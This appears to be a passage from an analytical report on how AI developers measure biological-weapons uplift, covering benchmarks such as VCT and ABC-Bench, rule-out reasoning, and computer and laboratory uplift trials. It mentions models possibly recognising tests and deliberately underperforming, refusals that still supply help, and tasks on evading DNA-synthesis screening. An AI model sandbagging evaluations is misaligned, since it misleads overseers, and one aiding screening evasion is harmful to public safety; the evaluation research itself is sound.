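Developers can't measure a biology benchmark's error rates directly, but the way specialists write and score the questions gives a good idea of which mistakes to expect.

### Writing and scoring the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains troubleshooting questions, written and reviewed by specialists, about methods that could serve both research and misuse. SecureBio says the questions leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks model scores, the answers are hard to find through web searches, so a model that can supply them adds to what people can easily find online.

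Each question has a list of statements, and the model must pick every correct one and no others. A random guess on a question with five statements has about a 3% chance of being right, compared with 20% on a standard multiple-choice question with five options and one correct answer. Ho and Berg note that this format is harder for models than writing a free answer for a grader to mark.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. Developers use this *expert baseline* as a pass mark.

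Models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run all the questions repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% over at least ten runs, with a margin of 0.3 points. That margin covers only the variation between runs. A different set of 322 similar questions could easily give a score three points higher or lower.

Benchmark makers often keep some or all of their questions private, because a model that has seen the answers in training can recite them. They may also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data. But outsiders can't check the quality of private questions.

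Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the other two benchmarks that developers used most in 2025. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model must find errors inserted into public laboratory protocols. These errors may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP was designed for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz.

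Newer benchmarks give AI agents a whole task, along with software tools and often web access. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a given sequence, getting fragments past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot to join DNA. Software checks the finished work and gives partial credit. Biologists with programming experience provided the baseline, with up to five hours for each task and $200 for finishing it. They averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, in that order, and every model that answered beat the median expert. In a real laboratory, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA in all three attempts.

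### The rule-out argument

A low score on a benchmark like VCT is more informative than a high one. A model that can't solve common laboratory problems, even when testers try hard to get good answers, probably can't guide a novice through making a virus. A high score doesn't show that a model can do so, because it might still fail at something the benchmark doesn't measure, such as helping someone with poor hand technique. Anthropic similarly describes one of its newer tests as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences.

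Suppose, as in the previous section's worked example, that the developer starts with a 5% probability that its model is dangerous, and that a benchmark flags any model that reaches the expert baseline. If the benchmark flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a model that falls short has only a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. The developer can then skip the safeguards, which makes the test worth about $0.47B. A flag raises the probability to 14%, but the developer would have applied safeguards without the test.

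As AI improves, a growing number of harmless models reach the expert baseline, so the test loses its value for identifying dangerous models, even if the questions are as good as ever.

Ho and Berg report that in early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on biology benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, didn't reach even Anthropic's most cautious thresholds. But Cai reports that GPT-4o, released the same year, matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out biological risk from Claude Opus 4.

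Anthropic now applies the rule-out argument to a harder question, whether a model can help with new biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not new ones, partly because the model shares several weaknesses with an earlier one. Benchmarks may not support this conclusion for long. In one test of RNA design, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The model beat 90% of them at predicting how well sequences would work, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human.

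### Which benchmarks still separate models

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. VCT is saturated even though the best models still get about 40% of the questions wrong.

Its scores have also nearly stopped rising. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, according to TakeOverBench. Claude Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. In September, Anthropic reported 55% for Claude Opus 5, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Mythos 5. On an older version of the company's test software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order. The remaining questions may be very hard, or experts may disagree about some of the answers.

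The table compares VCT with other benchmarks. The last row comes from LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, a blog post by a company that makes its own benchmarks. The ABC-Bench rows leave out attempts a model refused.

| Benchmark | Expert average or pass mark | Recent models | Room to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 55–59% | Very little |
| Long virology planning tasks | 80% | 79–100% | Little |
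| ABC-Bench: robot programming | 20% | 51–100% | Little at the top |
| ABC-Bench: fragment design | 33% | 70–100% | Little at the top |
| ABC-Bench: screening evasion | 22% | 39–78% | Some |
| LatchBio: long spatial biology tasks | Not stated | 11%, 25%, 39% | A lot |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on screening evasion because no published method exists for them to follow.

A benchmark can distinguish between models without showing a developer much about how dangerous they are. On a version of the screening task that Anthropic uses, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so models still have plenty of room to improve. But Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. LatchBio's tasks have another limitation, since analysing where molecules are in a tissue is very different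 from making a virus.

Individual questions also differ in how much they reveal. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

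where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question gives about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success, and about 25 times smaller when the chance is 99%. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer provide useful information but that a harder group still does, and that recent progress is concentrated in this group. They describe its link to real-world risk as theoretical.

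OpenAI has started to use harder material too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that academics have not yet published. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments.

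### Errors that make a model look safer

Errors that lower a score are the most serious, because a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. They also directly weaken the argument that a low score rules out danger.

Under-elicitation, the most familiar of these errors, occurs when testers get less out of a model than a determined user could with better prompts, better tools or further training. Liu and colleagues found an example by accident when o4-mini-high did better with the real robot than in simulation. In the laboratory, an assistant showed the model each error message until its program ran. In the simulation, the model had software for checking its work but didn't always use it thoroughly.

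Refusals also lower scores. Three of the eight models in Liu and colleagues' study refused the screening-evasion task on every attempt, so the finding that models beat the median expert doesn't cover them. Testers can leave out refused questions, but those that remain may be easier or harder than average. They can also test a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic did this in several tests of Mythos 5.1, but found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

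A model can also refuse and help in the same answer. In one protein-design task, every answer from GPT-5.5 included a refusal, but SecureBio found that the "alternative" it offered often met many of the criteria for the original task. A tester who scored every refusal as zero would have missed this.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do, and SecureBio says nobody has conclusively solved this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

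Developers mostly have incentives to understate what their models can do. A worrying score can lead to a delay or to safeguards that annoy customers, so a developer has a reason not to test too hard. It could even train a model to do badly on one well-known benchmark while the model's underlying ability kept growing. Ho and Berg suggest trusting outside testers more for this reason, but point out that outsiders may not get access to a model before its release.

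### Errors that make a model look more dangerous

Leaked answers raise a model's score without making it more useful to an attacker. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of leaks, and using unpublished experimental results almost removes it.

Benchmarks also usually make a model look too dangerous when their questions don't closely match real laboratory work. A benchmark question describes the problem clearly and includes the relevant facts, while a novice may not notice the problem or know which facts to mention. OpenAI says that benchmarks based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined chats from the Active Site trial and found that models had often given wrong advice.

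Benchmark scores are only weakly linked to risk, so they can also understate it. SecureBio notes that coding agents suddenly became far more useful once they were good enough for real software work. If biology has a similar threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score could accompany a large rise in risk, and nobody knows where that threshold would be.

A human baseline that is too low makes models look better than they are. ABC-Bench required biologists to write code for work they would normally do with a design program or by hand, and several lost marks through programming mistakes. Only 9 to 13 people completed each task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these experts could probably have done better, so the models' lead over them is less impressive than it looks.

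### Epoch AI's critique and SecureBio's reply

In a 2025 critique for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, Ho and Berg looked at what eight companies had published about biological risk. They found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the well-known benchmarks were already saturated, and the companies described their other tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what those tests measured.

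Ho and Berg also argue that the tests don't address the objection of the strongest sceptics, who think would-be attackers lack hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They conclude that the tests aren't strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons. But they largely agree with Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

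SecureBio accepts most of these criticisms but still claims that benchmarks give the best evidence for the money. It replies that people who dismiss benchmarks are demanding better evidence than the field can afford or produce quickly enough to keep up with new releases.

Speed is a strong argument for benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that its testers got access to the OpenAI model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Their final report was ready on November 13, before the public release on November 17. No laboratory trial could have produced a result in those three weeks. The testers found no step change in biological ability, but an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused the screening-evasion task. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused.

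The claim about money is harder to accept as a general rule, because even a cheap benchmark is poor value once it flags every new model. SecureBio's argument is strongest for benchmarks on which models still score badly, and for tests that find safeguard gaps a developer can fix before release.

### Cost per useful year

The table divides the building costs given earlier by the number of years that a benchmark stays useful, and leaves out running costs.

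| Useful life | VCT ($0.4M) | LAB-Bench ($2.9M) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.6M a year | $11.6M a year |
| 1 year | $0.4M a year | $2.9M a year |
| 3 years | $0.13M a year | $0.97M a year |

This comparison assumes that the result of the $1.9M Active Site trial stays relevant for a year. Per year of useful life, VCT is then almost five times cheaper than the trial if it also lasts a year, but only slightly cheaper if it lasts three months. LAB-Bench has to last about 18 months to match the trial's cost per year.

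Rapid progress in AI makes a trial's result outdated sooner too. If the trial and VCT both became outdated after three months, the trial would still cost almost five times as much as VCT. A benchmark loses its price advantage only if models surpass it faster than they make the trial outdated, which is most likely when the benchmark's pass mark is close to what models can already do.

How long VCT stays useful depends on the purpose. When it was published in April 2025, GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist, so it was almost no use for showing that leading models fall short of experts, though some developers had used it earlier under another name. It was useful for comparing leading models for about a year, until scores levelled off in 2026. It is still useful as part of a long-term record. SecureBio now publishes scores that cover more than three years and nine companies, and models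 tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to link the two.

### Why a tenth benchmark adds little

A developer that doubts one benchmark learns less than it might expect from running several more. Cai says that trends in biology scores tend to follow trends in other fields, which suggests that much of what biology benchmarks measure is general ability. Biology benchmarks also share many errors. For example, any benchmark that leaves out physical work will tend to overstate what a clumsy novice could do with the model's help.

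Suppose a developer averages *k* benchmarks that are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*. The average is then as informative as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

benchmarks with independent errors. If *r* is 0.8, an illustrative figure, nine benchmarks are worth 1.216 independent ones and ten are worth 1.220. Even a thousand would be worth less than 1.25. If *r* is 0.3, the tenth benchmark raises the total from 2.65 to 2.70. The correlation that matters is between the errors, because accurate benchmarks would also give similar scores.

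SecureBio says that many good benchmarks together can reveal subtle differences between models. This is compatible with the calculation, because averaging reduces random variation between runs and questions, though it doesn't reduce an error that all the benchmarks share.

SecureBio's tests show how much benchmarks can overlap. GPT-5.5 beat essentially every expert on VCT and on three other question sets, covering molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare specialist knowledge. After the first result, the other three were not surprising. Tasks that need different skills can give more varied results. On ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% for fragment design but 51% for robot programming. LatchBio found that Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on six of seven benchmarks but did worse at analysing epigenomic data, which concern how cells switch genes on and off.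 So a developer with nine question-based benchmarks would probably learn more from a test with different weaknesses than from a tenth set of questions.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Outsiders can judge how serious these errors are only if developers explain how they ran their tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Outsiders can grade a developer's report against its six-part checklist, which covers the threat that a test addresses, how its makers built and scored it, how testers drew out the model's ability, how the model performed, how humans performed, and what the developer concluded.

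| If a report leaves out | Readers can't judge |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model and which safeguards the testers used | Whether a low score reflects lack of ability or refusals |
| The prompts, tools and other methods used | Whether a determined user could get better results |
| The number of runs and the margin of error | Whether a change of a few points is real |
| Who the experts were and how they took the test | What "better than experts" means |
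| Which result would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer chose its standard after seeing the score |

Developers often omit information needed to interpret their scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that some change a published benchmark without clearly explaining how, which makes it hard to compare their scores with anyone else's. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 set one threshold at five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, without saying whether scores could exceed 100%. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google and Anthropic both described tests but withheld the results.

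When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a poor benchmark could still get a good grade if it is described thoroughly.

In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that it had updated its VCT software and gave scores from both versions, so readers can tell that the order of two models depends on the software. Its report on Mythos 5.2 two months later was less clear about what would count as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for help with new weapons, but says Anthropic should explain what kind of higher score would have meant that it had.

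## Uplift trials done on a computer

Benchmarks test a model by itself, while computer-based uplift trials also test how well people use it. Participants might troubleshoot an experiment on paper, draft a laboratory protocol or write code to design DNA fragments. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Graders mark everyone's work against an answer key or a rubric, and sometimes compare it with specialists' work.

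If the organisers assign people to the groups at random, the difference in scores between them estimates uplift directly. A benchmark score can't do this, because it doesn't show how well the same people would have done with a search engine. But the trial leaves out manual skill, equipment, materials and the ways a sound protocol can go wrong in the lab.

### Early trials at RAND and OpenAI

Two trials from early 2024 found little effect, but neither could have ruled out a moderate one.

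*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a trial in which 36 specialists, students and novices worked in teams to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans made with one model scored slightly lower and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the public versions of the models and had trouble getting past refusals, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Because people worked in teams, there were far fewer plans to compare than participants.

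OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. The trial had 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the PhDs' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each arm, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is around 0.8 standard deviations or larger. With an effect of 0.8, the average AI user would outscore nearly 80% of the control group.

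### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used stronger models and a wider range of tasks. Participants in the AI group could switch between leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Six of the eight task sets consisted of questions: VCT, LAB-Bench, one set each on molecular biology and human pathogens, a set of research problems called World Class Biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard academic questions. The other two were ABC-Bench and a long virology design task. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question and up to 13 hours for the virology task.

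The table gives average scores for some of the tasks. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (best model 21.1%) |
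| ABC-Bench: fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and so overstates the change in accuracy. The effect is large, although novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

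The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the questions in the first six sets, alternating between having AI and not having it in a fixed order. This controls for differences between people, but people could use what they learned from a model on later questions without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller. Only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned, and they were split across four long tasks, which left perhaps six to eight people per group in each task.

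Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the question sets. The experts might have closed some of the gap with as much time.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology questions, someone who copied the models' answers would have scored about twice as high as the participants did. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person doing it can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which these novices often couldn't do.

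This weakens the case for running such a trial on tasks that a model can finish by itself. A benchmark costs less, and the model's higher score on it is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve by trusting the model. The same novices might also do much better with the same model a year later, once they had learned to use it.

Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception, since people with AI beat even the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the organisers stopped collecting data for that test early.

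AI didn't help on the long virology task. The organisers had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, so there was little need to search for information. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result suggests that uplift depends heavily on what the control group starts with. If an attacker already has the right paper, a model that is good at finding papers adds little.

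Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure comes from what participants happened to write in their notes, and many of the questions, such as those in VCT, were chosen to avoid openly hazardous material. A model that answers them may be working as its developer intended.

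### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Developers can test a model before release and with its refusals removed, but few have published trials of this kind. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers seven developers and lists only one trial, by Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 trial, apparently because it counts only recent models.

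Anthropic has also run a series of harder trials, in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence write a complete protocol for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders award points for each part of the protocol and count how many of 18 possible *critical failures* it contains. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail.

| Model used | Average critical failures | Average score | Score relative to control group |
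|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 | 0.40 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 0.67 | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Accounts differ | Accounts differ |
| Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 | – | – |

Protocols have tended to improve over successive trials, but the trials aren't strictly comparable. In the trial in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5, participants had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group also did better. Opus 4.6 appears to be worse than Opus 4.5, perhaps because participants using it had only three days, or by chance.

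Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said it would treat either of two results as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The AI group's average score was 1.97 times the control group's. An average 0.01 higher would have passed the first threshold, and with 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, chance could easily have made that difference.

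For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead set the threshold at fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The AI group's average of 4.3 would have been an important signal under the earlier threshold but was well above the new one. The stricter threshold is reasonable because even one critical failure would ruin the procedure. But when a developer changes its threshold between models, it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the danger has grown.

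Anthropic reports that the protocols in the Mythos Preview trial were significantly better than the control group's, but it gives the average scores only in a chart, and published accounts of those scores conflict. One account gives 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, an uplift of 1.7 times. *Section 2* gives 0.27 for the control group, so the uplift would be 2.4 times if the AI score is the same. The twofold level that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 lies between these two estimates. The control group had six people and the Mythos Preview group had twelve. A comparison of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect that most people would call large.

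Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview by itself five times, with extra software tools. Its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that biologists wrote using the same model. So people with PhDs added little to what the model could write alone, and five automated runs gave much the same evidence as twelve biologists with 16 hours each.

Later exercises tested whether AI could replace a specialist. To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using AI and asked each pair for a plan to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. This harmless task requires some of the same skills as designing a weapon. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

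When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Both results could mean that AI removed most of the specialists' advantage, or that the specialists kept a real advantage that the exercises were too small to detect. With three pairs on each side, all three specialist pairs would outrank the other three by chance one time in 20. No pair worked without AI, so the graders were guessing how much time it saved.

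### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teaming is quicker because it needs no control group. For Opus 4.5, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and wrote a report. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate the model's uplift on a common scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

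Experts giving these ratings have no control group to compare with, so each has to guess how far they, or a less skilled attacker, would have got without the model. Their guesses can differ widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. Experts can also overrate a model outside their own field. Several of those who tested Mythos Preview said that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that they might have missed its errors there.

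Red-teaming is better at showing how a model fails, because an expert can follow up a suspicious answer, which a fixed task doesn't allow. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and that some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors, while others carried them into their plans. These findings are useful evidence about who would benefit from the model, though they don't measure how much.

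*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological ("CB") risk, agrees that the model probably can't replace the expertise needed for a new weapon. But it objects that this conclusion depends on slow, subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with no sign that anyone outside the company checked them. Adding experts would reduce the effect of individual opinions but wouldn't correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as underestimating what people can do with a search engine.

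### Costs, grading and the control group

Participants' pay is a small part of the cost. The larger expense is probably the time of the people who design the tasks, run the trial and mark the work. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks. If everyone had used all the time allowed, the total would have been roughly $44,000 to $88,000, depending on whether the published numbers of participants cover both groups or only one. In the Mythos Preview trial, 28 biologists had 16 hours each. Even at $200 an hour, their pay would have been about $90,000, a small fraction of what the Active Site laboratory trial cost.

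Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but a specialist has to mark protocols. Anthropic's graders used a 96-point rubric on 33 protocols, which means more than 3,000 points to check even if only one person marks each protocol. A simpler rubric would be cheaper, but graders would be more likely to miss an error that ruins the procedure.

Rubric scores can also depend on how much detail an answer includes rather than on the ability being tested. When Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on an automated virology task, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps on the rubric, and saw no real loss of ability. The same problem could exaggerate uplift in a trial. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI made participants' written responses longer and slightly less clear, so a grader who counts details might give them extra marks. A grader might also recognise AI-written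 text and realise that the participant was in the AI group.

The choice of participants limits which threat models a trial can inform. About two-thirds of the added risk in Righetti's AI scenario comes from STEM graduates. Zhang and colleagues gave their troubleshooting questions mainly to people with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, and gave the technically trained participants coding tasks instead. Anthropic's protocol trials used PhDs. We therefore learn least from these trials about troubleshooting and protocol writing by STEM graduates, the group that matters most in Righetti's scenario. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than someone who has spent months planning an attack.

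Keeping AI away from the control group is getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search tab without them, and logged the use of models on the study's own platform. They couldn't rule out use elsewhere, but most of those doing the written tasks worked in person for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat. Even a little cheating can make the uplift look smaller. If AI raises accuracy from 5% to 17%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's accuracy would be 7.4%, and the apparent uplift would fall from 3.4 times to 2.3 times.

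A control group that uses no AI raises a different problem, because few people still work that way. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, which shows how much AI has added since then. A developer deciding whether to release one more model also needs to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more useful for this than the comparison with the internet-only group.

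### Does a better plan make success more likely?

A higher score on a protocol may hardly change its chance of working. If critical failures occur independently and the number per protocol follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting random errors, then the chance that a protocol has none is *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number per protocol.

| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
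|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.1% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1.4% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's new level) | 17% |

Cutting failures from 6.6 to 4.3 adds about one percentage point to the chance of a flawless protocol. A further drop of similar size, to 1.8, adds 15 points. Real errors aren't independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how steady progress on a rubric could suddenly become dangerous. They also support Anthropic's decision to judge the trial by its critical failures rather than its average score.

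Someone then has to carry out the protocol, so the chance of success is the chance of having a workable plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 5% to 17%, a novice who could follow such a plan 2% of the time goes from a 0.1% chance of success to 0.34%. A trained biologist who could follow it half the time goes from 2.5% to 8.5%. Both chances rise 3.4-fold, but the biologist's gain in percentage points is 25 times as large. A written trial can't show this difference, because it measures only the plan.

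The calculation could also understate uplift. A real attacker can notice that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again, while a participant in a written trial gets no feedback from an experiment. Anthropic's graders count every critical failure as fatal, but a skilled person might find and fix some of them in the laboratory.

AI can also make people confident in a bad plan. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants with AI who were completely sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% in the control group. Acting on a wrong answer in a laboratory could waste weeks of work. Anthropic warned in its Opus 4.5 report that written protocols may correlate poorly with real-world execution, and said of Mythos Preview that a large gap would remain even with a perfect protocol. The models in Zhang and colleagues' trial were from about the same period as those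 in the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues found that AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

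## Uplift trials in a laboratory

Even a good written plan can fail in the laboratory, and only an uplift trial there can test whether AI helps people carry it out. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier public trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. The Active Site trial had 153, so most of what we know about uplift in the laboratory comes from it.

### Design of the Active Site trial

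The organisers recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They were therefore closer to the STEM graduates in Righetti's risk model than to the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between late June and late August 2025. They worked alone on pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series of tasks, which models how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence but uses a harmless substitute. The organisers gave only a goal for each task. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list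 that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check the assignment. Both groups used supplied laptops and phones, which blocked email and messaging and let them read forums but not post. The organisers also blocked chatbots and AI answers in search results for the internet-only group. The AI group's models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards should have affected the result less than in RAND's 2024 trial.

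Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work didn't. Two coordinators collected the samples, which carried only code names, and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the organisers counted them as failures. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

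The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The organisers also registered their main question publicly before the trial began, which made it harder to change the question to fit the results.

### Results for the planned outcomes

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The table also shows the success rates the organisers assumed when choosing the trial's size. *P* is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect.

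| Task | Assumed: internet only | Assumed: with AI | Actual: internet only | Actual: with AI | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

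The organisers made some changes after registering the trial. Once it was under way, but before the investigators knew who was in which group, they registered a detailed analysis plan. It replaced the original statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when there are few successes. They also lowered several pass marks. The largest change was to the virus production task, where they cut the amount of virus needed to pass to a fifth of the original figure because the supplied materials had made the first target unrealistic. They made this change after the trial had finished but before they could see the results by group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either side.

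Cell culture gave the clearest sign that AI helped. The AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner on average, and the difference in time was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others (*P* = 0.025). The organisers had planned this as a supporting analysis, but they tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one looked significant. The result is encouraging evidence of a real effect on this one task, but it isn't conclusive.

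### Results from the exploratory analyses

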